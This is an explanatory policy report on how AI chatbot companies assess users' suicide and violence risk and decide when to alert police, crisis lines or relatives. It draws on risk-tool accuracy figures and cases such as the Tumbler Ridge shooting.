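ASIS International's *Portrait of a Shooter* reports that leakage, which means telling a third party about an intended attack, occurred in 56% of the 63 cases. The US Secret Service's *What is a behavioral threat assessment in school?* (2025) reports that most school attackers also communicated their intent, and half did some planning that others could have observed. It is unclear whether a message to ChatGPT counts as leakage, because a user may feel that they are telling someone or may treat the chat as a diary. Silver and colleagues class journals and computer drives as private material that others probably could not have known about until after the attack.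 If chats are more like diaries, reviewers can see evidence that police usually get only after an attack, but the leakage statistics may not apply to that evidence.

| | Suicide-risk assessment | Threat assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A patient who may need care | A person whose behaviour has alarmed someone |
| Main questions | Ideation, plan, means, past attempts | Grievance, leakage, target, preparation, capacity to attack |
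| Other evidence | Medical history, family and carers | Relatives, colleagues, police and school records, public posts, sometimes a search |
| Usual response | Treatment, safety planning, follow-up | Support, monitoring, police action where necessary |

There are also several tools for assessing the risk of violence, most designed for prisons and secure hospitals. An actuarial tool, such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), converts facts about a person into a probability. With a structured professional judgement tool, such as the HCR-20, the assessor goes through a fixed list of factors and then decides how high the risk is.

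TRAP-18 is a tool of the second type for assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes its eight warning behaviours and ten longer-standing characteristics. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, which the tool's developer co-wrote, reports that four of the warning behaviours have distinguished attackers from non-attackers in several studies. The four are a move from grievance to preparation, identification with earlier attackers or a violent cause, a burst of activity related to the target, and signs that the person sees violence as the only option left.

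OpenAI's "structured criteria", which it applies flexibly, sound closest to structured professional judgement. The Secret Service doesn't use such tools, but it recommends that police who use them choose ones that researchers have shown to be reliable and valid for targeted violence specifically, and let assessors depart from the tool when a case calls for it. OpenAI allows that flexibility, but its post offers no evidence that its criteria are valid.

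### What a transcript leaves out

OpenAI's reviewers have only what the user has typed into the company's product. In a full assessment, police interview the person at length, talk to relatives, friends and employers, check criminal, school and mental health records, and may search the person's home if the law allows it. Even a preliminary police inquiry can include an interview and a criminal records check.

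A transcript is good evidence on a few of the Secret Service's themes, such as fixations, an interest in violence and despair. It gives only the user's version of a divorce or a dismissal. A reviewer will learn about a criminal record, a gun in the house or a colleague who has started to avoid the user only if the user mentions it. Assessors also compare how someone behaves at home, at work and online, because inconsistencies can be a sign that the person is hiding a plan. A reviewer can't make that comparison, and may not know whether the account holder is the person typing.

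The reviewer also can't talk to the user. The Secret Service suggests that officers tell a person they are worried he might hurt someone and want to help him find a better way forward. He may lie, but the officers can watch him answer and check what he says with his family. The chatbot would not probe for names, places or dates under the harm-to-others protocol by Areias and colleagues. When reviewers find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI tries to close the account immediately, which cuts off further evidence from it.

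For suicide, the reviewer's lack of contact with the user is an even bigger problem, because clinicians assess suicide risk by talking to the patient. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition* found that, among patients referred after self-harm in England, the patients' and clinicians' own judgements predicted repeat self-harm better than risk scales did. The user's own view of their risk is therefore valuable evidence. The assistant can ask for it straight away, but a reviewer has to rely on the assistant having asked.

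Unlike an interview, a transcript may contain months of messages, some written during a crisis, from a user who would say much less to a psychiatrist with the power to detain them. This might make transcripts better evidence than the records most existing assessment tools rely on. But the reviews of those tools cover interviews, case files and medical records, so they can't show whether transcripts are better.

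### How well the tools predict

A tool's sensitivity is how often it flags people who later act, and its specificity is how often it leaves people who don't act unflagged. Reviewers mainly need to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who go on to act. This share depends heavily on how common the act is in the group.

Spittal and colleagues combined studies of machine-learning tools that predict suicide and self-harm, mostly from medical and insurance records. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of nine widely used tools for predicting violence, sexual offences and general crime, with data on 24,847 people. The table compares the results for suicide and for violent offending.

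| | Suicide | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group who acted | 0.7% in a year | 32% (median) |
| Sensitivity | 45% | 92% |
| Specificity | 95% | 36% |
| Positive predictive value | 6% | 41% |
| Share of unflagged people who did not act | 99% | 91% |

The violence tools' higher share of correct flags, 41% against 6%, partly reflects how common violence was among the people tested. About a third of the people in a typical sample committed violence, so even random flags would have been right about a third of the time. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* notes that researchers have tested such tools mostly on offenders and forensic psychiatric patients, and less on the general public. The table counts everyone at moderate or high risk as flagged, which produced false alarms for 64% of the people who stayed non-violent. If OpenAI ran a tool with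 that error rate on 900 million users, it would wrongly flag about 576 million of them.

Unlike the violence tools, the suicide tools flag few people and miss more than half of those who die. Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017), in *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, required a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 50% before calling a suicide-risk instrument accurate enough. The suicide tools fail that standard on sensitivity, and the violence tools would fail it on specificity.

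Spittal and colleagues found the machine-learning tools no better than older risk scales. Only three of their 53 studies had a low risk of bias. They also calculated that in the general population, where they put the suicide rate at 0.01% a year, only about one flag in a thousand would be right. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), sent in the UK, puts the positive predictive value of suicide-risk tools below 5% and concludes that they are wrong more than 95% of the time, but that error rate applies only to the people they flag. The tools are usually right about everyone else, which is easy when the outcome is so rare.

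More recent research on violence is no more encouraging. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen patient who reoffends higher than one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. The tools they could compare scored between 0.64 and 0.72, and 49 of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias.

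Tools for extremist violence have even less support. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found no study that assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. TRAP-18 did fairly well at separating known attackers from other people, but the researchers scoring the cases could already have known the outcomes. The tools' false-alarm rates in real use are unknown. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues still consider them useful as lists of things to look for, and OpenAI's reviewers could reasonably use them that way.

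### Why NICE advises against predicting suicide

In 2022 NICE advised clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or is discharged. Clinicians should instead focus on the person's needs and how to keep them safe, as the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains. NICE also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. In 2025 England's health service extended this advice from people who have self-harmed to mental health patients generally.

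One reason is that suicidal impulses change quickly, and some people have no intention of acting until a few minutes before they do. Another is that clinicians had rated about 80% of the mental health patients who died by suicide as low risk at their last contact, according to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*. Such ratings could still be informative. If clinicians had rated 95% of all their patients as low risk, the other 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, and each of them would be nearly five times as likely to die by suicide as a low-risk patient. But a service that helped only the high-risk group would still miss most of the people who died.

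Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE had little evidence for such firm advice. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies, both comparing the judgements of different kinds of staff, and the committee relied mainly on its own experience. Nobody has shown that services with prediction tools deny care more often than services without them. Fazel helped develop some of the tools the article defends, but the criticism of NICE's evidence seems fair. Seyedsalehi and Fazel still want researchers to test the tools' effect on patients before hospitals adopt them. A 2024 US guideline for the military and veterans recommends screening for suicide risk but leaves open whether prediction models reduce suicides.

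Clinical guidelines are more favourable to violence tools than to suicide tools. Ogonah and colleagues note that European guidance recommends structured tools for forensic psychiatry and that US guidance describes them as a useful memory aid. The violence tools are not very accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that violence is much more common among forensic patients than suicide is in most groups. Another is that releasing a dangerous patient puts other people at risk.

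NICE wrote its advice for people who treat patients, which OpenAI doesn't do. But the NICE committee feared that services would deny care to patients with low scores, and a company would make the same mistake if it showed crisis lines only to users with high scores. Showing a crisis line takes almost no effort, so everyone who mentions suicidal thoughts should see one. The company could still use scores to decide which conversations an employee reads first, as long as users with low scores get the same reply.

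### A worked example with assumed numbers

OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Suppose that in a given week one user in a million is planning violence, an invented figure, and 0.15% are planning suicide, OpenAI's estimate from 2025. Suppose also that a detector, better than any a company has reported, catches 99% of the planners in either group and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

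| | Planning violence | Planning suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are planning it | 900 | 1.35 million |
| Correct flags | 891 | About 1.34 million |
| Wrong flags | About 900,000 | About 0.9 million |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 0.1% | About 60% |

About three in five of the detector's suicide flags are correct, compared with about one in a thousand of its violence flags. The detector is the same in both cases, and the rates differ only because people plan suicide more often than they plan violence.

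Suppose human reviewers then check the violent cases, recognising 95% of the real planners and wrongly passing on 1% of the harmless users. They would pass on about 846 real planners and 9,000 harmless people, so roughly one in twelve of the people passed on would be a real planner. The detector and the reviewers together would have missed 54 planners.

A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a planner by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 0.99/0.001, or 990. This raises the odds from 1 to 1 million to about 1 to 1,010. Confirmation by the reviewers multiplies them by another 95 (0.95/0.01), which brings them to about 1 to 11. A positive result from the suicide risk tools that Spittal and colleagues reviewed multiplies the odds by only about 10.

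This result depends heavily on the invented figure for violence. If ten users in a million were planning an attack, the reviewers would pass on about 8,500 real planners and the same 9,000 harmless people, so nearly half the cases would be right. On the other hand, the example favors the reviewers because it assumes that their mistakes are independent of the detector's. The harmless users flagged by such an accurate detector would include people writing very convincing fiction and people venting extreme anger at a former spouse, and the reviewers would be judging the same words that triggered the false alarms.

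For the same reason, an in-depth investigation won't help much if the investigator only rereads the chat. Threat assessors can judge more accurately by using interviews and records, but OpenAI mostly can't get these. It therefore has to choose between reporting many harmless people and requiring so much evidence from the chat that it misses people who are planning violence.

The workload is also a problem. If each conversation took ten minutes to read, 900,000 violence flags a week would keep about 4,000 reviewers busy full-time. The roughly 9,800 cases they referred would still need a proper assessment. By comparison, North Carolina's state threat assessment unit had 12 staff when the Secret Service wrote its guide.

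With suicide, reviewers would less often have to rule out a false alarm, but far more people would need help. Half-hour calls to all 2.2 million flagged users every week would take about 30,000 full-time staff. OpenAI could instead call only those at highest risk. In one study cited by Spittal and colleagues, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. Such scores are much better than chance, so using them to decide whom to call would be sensible for a small team. But more than half of the attempts and deaths were among the other 95%, who would get no call.

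Most suicidal users will therefore have to rely for help on the assistant's reply and the people and services it directs them to. Reviewers of conversations flagged for possible violence will spend nearly all their time clearing harmless people. If a company let its software call the police without human review, it would make about a thousand mistaken reports for every correct one.

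## When to tell the police about a threat to others

In June 2025 OpenAI's staff decided that one user's conversations about gun violence did not justify a call to the Canadian police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI has since loosened its rule for police referrals and now makes about 15 a week. Anthropic reported at least two of its users in August and September 2026.

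### The Tumbler Ridge case in order

OpenAI had stepped up its monitoring earlier in 2025, after a man set off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day. One of the company's investigators later found that he had asked ChatGPT about his preparations five days before the explosion. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI then created an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, where software alerts staff to users who seem to be getting more dangerous.

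In June 2025 the monitoring system flagged the future shooter's account, more than once according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts and debated what to do. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policies but didn't contact the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the company hadn't done so because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

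OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed the shooter's second account until her name was public.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed six people at a school, five of them students, before killing herself, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. OpenAI told the police what it knew only after the shooting.

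The press revealed the ban ten days later, and Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, left the meeting disappointed and that the justice minister threatened new legislation. In her letter, sent two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that under its current criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today.

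OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the human review, the ban, the decision not to refer and the second account. The number of reviewers comes from press reports. The lawsuits' claims that leaders overruled a staff recommendation to refer the user and that ChatGPT's design contributed to the attack remain unproven. On 14 October US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with the shooter to plan the attack, and that charge is also unproven. The chat logs that Judge Corley ordered OpenAI to release should at least let outsiders judge how clear the warning was.

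It is hard to know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, because the police already knew the shooter. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, lists several mental health calls to the shooter's home and more than one involuntary hospital stay. Police had also seized guns from the household, but returned them after their lawful owner petitioned. Diab stresses that OpenAI knew little by comparison, since it had only the chats.

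His point can also support a referral. The police knew about the hospital stays and the guns, and OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios, but nobody knew about all three. An officer who did might have tried harder to keep the guns out of the house, if the referral had arrived in time.

### From "planning" to "risk"

In June 2025 OpenAI's reviewers looked for credible and imminent *planning*. By April 2026 the company was notifying the police of an imminent and credible *risk* of harm to others. OpenAI now accepts that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, means and timing in the chat. It also became firmer about involving the police, writing in August 2025 that it *may* refer such cases and in April 2026 that it notifies the police.

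OpenAI seems to have made at least some of this change before the shooting. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago". The shooter's account was already closed by then, and there is no sign that anyone reviewed it again under the new criteria. According to Diab, OpenAI promised Solomon in early March that it would review past cases. If it had done so as soon as it changed the criteria, the police might have heard about the account before the attack.

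The rule still says "imminent", but the word can no longer have its ordinary meaning. If it meant within days, the reviewers were right not to refer the account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and OpenAI would have no reason to refer it now. The company must be treating a threat with no date as possibly imminent. That is sensible, because people who have chosen a date don't always write it down. But it makes the threshold much lower, because most people who write angrily about violence don't give a date either.

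O'Leary's assurance about the June account is also hard to check. OpenAI already knew the user was a killer when it wrote, two days after a minister had threatened to legislate. A better test would be to mix the June conversations with several hundred similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes to apply the new criteria. If they flagged the shooter but also half of the other users, the change would look much less impressive.

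### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. Rijo points out that the company didn't break these down by country, agency or type of threat, or say how many led to arrests or charges. Rijo also notes that it published no figure for any earlier quarter. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals.

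Two hundred reports in a quarter is about 15 a week, from more than a billion users. The worked example in the previous section assumed that one user in a million was planning violence, and reviewers in that example referred 846 real planners every week. Either such planning is far rarer than the example assumed, or OpenAI reports only a small part of it.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and went home on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

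Judging by his release date, the police must have detained him around 20 June, so OpenAI made that referral before the quarter began. If the accusation is true, the referral may well have saved a child. But this one case can't show how many of the 200 users were dangerous.

OpenAI can also alert a teenager's parents without involving the police. Since July 2026 it has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their child's account over violence, and it is working on a similar alert for paused accounts, according to Constantin. A parent can lock up a gun or call a doctor the same evening. However, the alert doesn't reach families without linked accounts, and it could be dangerous if the teenager is angry with the parent who receives it. The first people the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed were members of her own family. In such cases OpenAI would need to tell someone else.

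OpenAI's first six-monthly Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised anonymised examples, an account of how it detects and investigates violence, and "relevant data", but no particular figures. Geist (2026), who teaches law at the University of Ottawa, argued in March that governments should start by making companies disclose their standards for escalation and how many reports they make to the authorities each year. OpenAI's report would answer most of the questions that Tumbler Ridge raised if it included the number of referrals by country, the number of cases that reviewers debated and dropped, and the share of referrals that the police considered worth pursuing. OpenAI could only get that last figure if police forces told it what they had found.

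### Anthropic's reports to the police

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking. As of 4 September, he had not been arrested or charged.

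Anthropic had good reason to take him seriously. A few days after his messages, security guards in the company's lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed. But the case was unusual because the company that had to judge the threat was also its target.

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next night, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Software flagged the messages, a review team read them because they were so severe, and Anthropic reported them to police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Prosecutors charged her with a felony under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of mass shootings or terrorism (Constantin, 2026, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*). According to the sheriff, she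 said she uses AI like a diary.

| | Tumbler Ridge | San Francisco | Lee County, Florida | Espírito Santo, Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the user wrote | Scenarios of gun violence | A claim to own a rifle and a named target | A threat to a sheriff's office, then news of a new gun | Allegedly, plans to kill his son and attack police |
| Time before the company told the police | About eight months, after the attack | More than three and a half days | Not public; charge filed within five days of the threat | Not public |
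| Who received the report | Canadian police | City police | Law enforcement; the threatened office made the arrest | The FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry |
| User's explanation | None known | A joke | A diary | Denies guilt |
| Result | Eight people killed | No arrest or charge by 4 September | Felony charge | 54 days in custody |

Both of Anthropic's reports seem defensible given what its reviewers could see, because each user had made an explicit threat and mentioned a gun. Neither message resembled the Tumbler Ridge conversations, which are not publicly known to have named a target, so these cases don't show what Anthropic would have done with that account.

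Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows the company to share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This includes damage to a building, and the passage on serious harm doesn't require the harm to be imminent. The policy therefore lets Anthropic report a very wide range of users, but it doesn't specify which ones the company will report.

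*AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*, by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publish on their websites. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it as Paper 367 in November 2026. Brinsa discusses the paper and adds his own criticism that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall short of it.

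OpenAI has published somewhat more, including a threshold and the stages of review, but not its structured criteria. Readers can't tell from published policies how closely reviewers follow them. These policies are also less relevant to Meta's Llama models, which people can run on their own computers.

### How high to set the threshold

*Between 988 and 911*, from the New York University Center on Tech Policy, proposes a strict rule under which companies would refer threats of serious violence to the police if the threats are credible, specific and imminent, and a person has reviewed them. Below that level, companies would use their own discretion, and they could direct users in crisis to the 988 line. Each company would have to publish a policy on escalating violent conversations and follow it.

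A strict threshold protects the novelists and angry employees who account for nearly all flags, and it gives the police something to act on. But it can miss real threats, because people often prepare for a long time and don't give details. The Las Vegas bomber asked his questions five days ahead, but according to ASIS, a 16-year-old in Finland spent months working on a manifesto and plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. A reviewer who waited for that plan to become imminent might have had a day or less to report it. If the Tumbler Ridge conversations named no target, they probably would not have met the requirement for a specific threat.

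OpenAI's flexible criteria could catch such cases, but with more false reports and less predictability for users. The company might also find it harder to rely on the emergency exception in US privacy law, if that law applies to chatbots at all.

A better rule might let a strong element make up for a weak one. A detailed plan to attack a school next spring should be reported to the police even though the date is far off, because they can use the time. A user who names nobody but writes at night that he has loaded a gun and is going out should also be reported. A user who has written for weeks about a manager he hates, without any plan, weapon or deadline, should not be reported. He needs a person to talk to, and a reviewer should check the account again later.

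### Who decides, and how fast

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that the police, not company employees, should determine which threats are credible. The police can check criminal records and visit a person's home. In the same article, Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, described a different approach, in which his team researches where a user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they appear able to carry out the threat. Some of the team's members come from law enforcement.

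A company that follows Marple's principle still has to use some judgement, because someone has to choose which conversations the police will see. But the principle suggests the company should ask whether a reasonable officer would want to know about the user, which is easier to answer than whether the user will attack. OpenAI makes 15 referrals a week worldwide, so it could send more borderline cases. If it sent thousands a week, it would face the objection of Mike German, a former FBI agent, who said the police can't do much with reports that aren't timely, relevant and actionable.

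Companies also have a conflict of interest. According to Marple, OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect badly on its product, since a conversation about a shooting might contain useful answers from ChatGPT. The lawsuits allege something similar about OpenAI's leaders. Marple wants lawmakers to require companies to report suspicious activity, as banks do.

Zadig fears that this would backfire in the United States. The Constitution limits searches by the government but generally not by private companies. If the law made companies do the police's work, courts might treat them as government agents and find their reviews of users' conversations to be unreasonable searches. The proposal from New York University partly avoids this problem because it imposes no general duty to monitor, and companies would act on what they found in checks they had chosen to make.

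An independent body could also receive the reports. Canadian banks report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence centre, which decides what to pass on to the police, and some commentators want trained threat assessors to do the same for chats. Diab accepts that this would reduce over-reporting and make someone clearly accountable. He objects that the assessors would still work from fragments of conversation, and that the system would still depend on companies scanning everything users write. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the police and health professionals.

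His objection about fragments is weaker if the body can check names against police and health records, which OpenAI couldn't do in June 2025. But many people would find a government office with both their chats and their medical history more alarming than a company with only the chats. A narrower version would let the assessors ask the police only whether they already have concerns about the person, and go no further if the police have none and the threat is vague.

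Speed matters most when a threat is imminent. In the San Francisco case, more than three and a half days passed between the message and the report, over a weekend. It isn't public when the software flagged the message or when someone first read it, so the delay could have come from detection, staffing or debate. A company that refers only imminent threats needs reviewers on nights and weekends who can call the police without waiting for an executive. Less urgent threats allow time for a second opinion, and a company could set a deadline of a day or two so that a threat doesn't go unreported because reviewers never reached a decision.

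### Whom to tell, and what to send

A report is most useful to the police where the user is, because they can reach the user. If the target lives elsewhere, the police there need it too. OpenAI's report about the Brazilian farmer went to the FBI, which forwarded it to the justice ministry in Brasília. This route lets an American company deal with an agency it knows, but each handover takes time. After Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police. Similar arrangements in every country would be expensive, and in some countries the police might use the information against a dissident who had only fantasised about killing a dictator. A company should be free to refuse to report to police who might do this.

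*Warning the target.* OpenAI says that in some sensitive cases it may contact others who are "best positioned to help", but the examples it gives are parents and trusted contacts, not potential victims. A warning would let the target stay away from home or work. It could also frighten someone over a joke or lead the target to confront the user. The company often won't be able to tell which of several people with the same name the user meant.

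The police are usually better placed to find the target and explain the danger, so a company should normally ask them to do this and record the request. If the police don't respond and the company can confidently identify the target, it might have to warn the target itself. Anthropic faced none of these difficulties in August because the target ran the company. In the Brazilian case, nobody could usefully warn an eight-year-old that his father might kill him, so the warning would have to go to another adult or a child protection agency.

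*What to include.* The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious flaw, because a one-word answer can be harmless or chilling depending on the question, and a user may have been continuing a story that the chatbot suggested. The replies might also show that the chatbot encouraged the user, which would help the defence and embarrass OpenAI. The company should send both sides of the exchanges around the threat, along with any earlier messages that change their meaning, such as a request to write a thriller. It doesn't need to send unrelated messages, such as questions about a skin rash.

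### What a ban does

Closing an account stops the user from getting more help from that product, but it also stops the company from seeing what they do there. Future of Good's *Danger was flagged, but not reported* argues that OpenAI's June 2025 ban dealt with the company's liability but left someone with violent thoughts cut off from any intervention. Her second account makes the ban look even less useful, since OpenAI had neither stopped her from using ChatGPT nor kept track of her.

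Leaving the account open also has drawbacks. If the user later attacked someone, the company would have to explain why it had kept serving a person it thought dangerous. Watching an unsuspecting user for the police also comes close to acting as a government agent, which worries Zadig.

If a company reports a user to the police, it would do better to agree the timing of the ban with them, so that the closed account doesn't alert the user to the report before officers arrive. Until then, it could restrict what the model will discuss with that user. Cases where the company bans a user without telling the police, as in June 2025, are harder, because it has judged the user too dangerous to keep as a customer, yet nobody contacts them afterwards.

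Counselling might fill part of that gap. ThroughLine, a company that OpenAI and Anthropic hire to direct users at risk of self-harm to crisis support, is exploring a service to prevent violent extremism, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The company is talking to the Christchurch Call, an initiative that governments and technology companies set up after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. If such a service existed, a ban notice could include a way to reach a counsellor. Many users would ignore it, but it would cost little and would give users who are frightened by their own thoughts someone to talk to.

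### Objections to reporting users

OpenAI has said it worries about reporting people whose threats turn out to be empty, because a police interrogation can be so distressing. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one that is likely to lead to harm. Human review reduces these mistakes but, as the error rates in the previous section suggest, can't come close to eliminating them. A mistaken referral may do little harm if officers show restraint. The police can close a case after one conversation, and the man in San Francisco appears to have suffered little beyond some publicity and the loss of his account. But the company can't control how officers respond, so it should set its threshold with a harsh response in mind.

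Reporting may also silence people who would never hurt anyone. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) described many users' anger when OpenAI first published its referral rule. Diab expects that if users believe anything they write could lead to a police report, some conversations will change or stop. When The Tyee (2026) raised this effect in March, nobody had studied it in people seeking help. Anger on social media is weak evidence of what people will later do, and users may soon forget about the rule.

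Fear of being reported could also discourage suicidal users from talking, even though OpenAI does not report them to the police. Someone who reads a headline about a woman arrested over her AI "diary" may not know that the rule for suicide is different. A company that wants suicidal users to keep talking has to explain the difference clearly, in the chat as well as in a blog post. It could also publish invented examples of conversations that it would and wouldn't refer to the police. This might teach a few dangerous people what to avoid writing, but they can already guess that a named target and a date will attract attention.

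The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes objects more to surveillance than to reporting. She told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a system for monitoring chats is "probably a bridge too far", although she takes seriously the danger that AI will help people carry out mass attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations, so a duty to report what they find would not create that surveillance. But it would make it harder for them to stop scanning later, and it would put pressure on smaller companies to start.

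The Florida arrest raises the separate question of whether private venting should be a crime. The woman apparently sent her threat only to Claude. A court may have to decide whether someone who types to software has threatened anyone, and the answer could depend on whether she should have known that employees might read it. The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, thinks users should know that they are "never truly anonymous". Deputies could hardly ignore a report that someone had threatened their office and acquired a gun, but they could have visited her, checked whether the gun existed and arranged an assessment without charging her with a felony. She may lose a job because of the charge, and it will not treat whatever made her write the threat at five in the morning. If people come to expect that reports lead to prosecution, companies will also have more reason not to report doubtful cases, including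 some where a visit would have helped.

### What US prosecutors asked for in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Twenty-one prosecutors signed, including all five New York City district attorneys. They want the companies to have people review high-risk conversations involving firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They also complained that OpenAI, whose existing rule is voluntary, has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others.

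The prosecutors propose a "crisis protocol" for anyone who shows an interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent. Under their proposal, users couldn't end the protocol by calling the conversation role play. This would close an obvious loophole, but it would also keep some novelists in the protocol when they are only writing fiction. In their letters, they also ask for published firearm policies and continuing audits, which could show whether companies follow their own rules.

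Under the proposal, a suicidal user who asks about guns would fall under the same protocol as someone threatening a colleague, and a person might read both conversations. Whether police or a crisis team responds matters more than the shared protocol. Sending clinicians would answer part of the objection about criminal charges. Clinicians would also suit a user like the woman in Florida better than an intelligence detective would, as long as police could secure the gun first. But many places have no crisis team, or have one only during the day, and a company with users in every country would have to find out where and when one is available.

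## Whom to tell when the user is at risk of suicide

OpenAI does not call the police about suicidal adults, but it will alert a friend or relative if the user has named one in advance. If an adult has named nobody, ChatGPT gives them a crisis-line number and encourages them to use it. By contrast, Meta is building a way to call emergency services for its chatbot's users, and counsellors on the main American crisis line must sometimes send help even if the caller objects.

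### From a phone number to emergency services

A company that learns a user may be suicidal has roughly five options, which the table lists from least to most intrusive.

| Option | Who learns of the risk | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line number | Nobody, unless the user calls | The user | Many people never call |
| Direct connection to a counsellor | A trained stranger | The user, with one tap | Depends on a counsellor being free |
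| Contact chosen in advance | A friend or relative | The user beforehand, then the company's reviewers | No use to someone who has named nobody |
| Parent | The parent of a teenager | The family links accounts, then reviewers decide | The parent may be part of the problem |
| Emergency services | Police or ambulance crews | The company | Possible force, involuntary hospital stay and medical bills |

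Giving the user a crisis line's number lets them decide whether to call, but Wise (2026) reports in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* that fewer than one in five people in crisis use the 988 line.

Most people who do call 988 find it helpful. Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and her colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after they had called (Psychiatric News, 2025). About 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from acting on their suicidal thoughts (Pew Charitable Trusts, *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes*, 2026). These figures probably overstate how much the service helps, because the researchers couldn't interview anyone who had died or who didn't want to talk to them. Pew also mentions a study that associates 988 contacts with fewer suicides among young Americans. That result doesn't depend on callers'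 own accounts, though something else may have caused the decline.

A chatbot can make calling a hotline easier. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a "one-touch" interface in its chatbot, Gemini, that appears when a conversation suggests a suicidal crisis and connects the user to a hotline immediately. This may help someone too exhausted or ashamed to dial a number and start speaking. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* notes that Google made the change while facing lawsuits that blame Gemini's design for self-harm.

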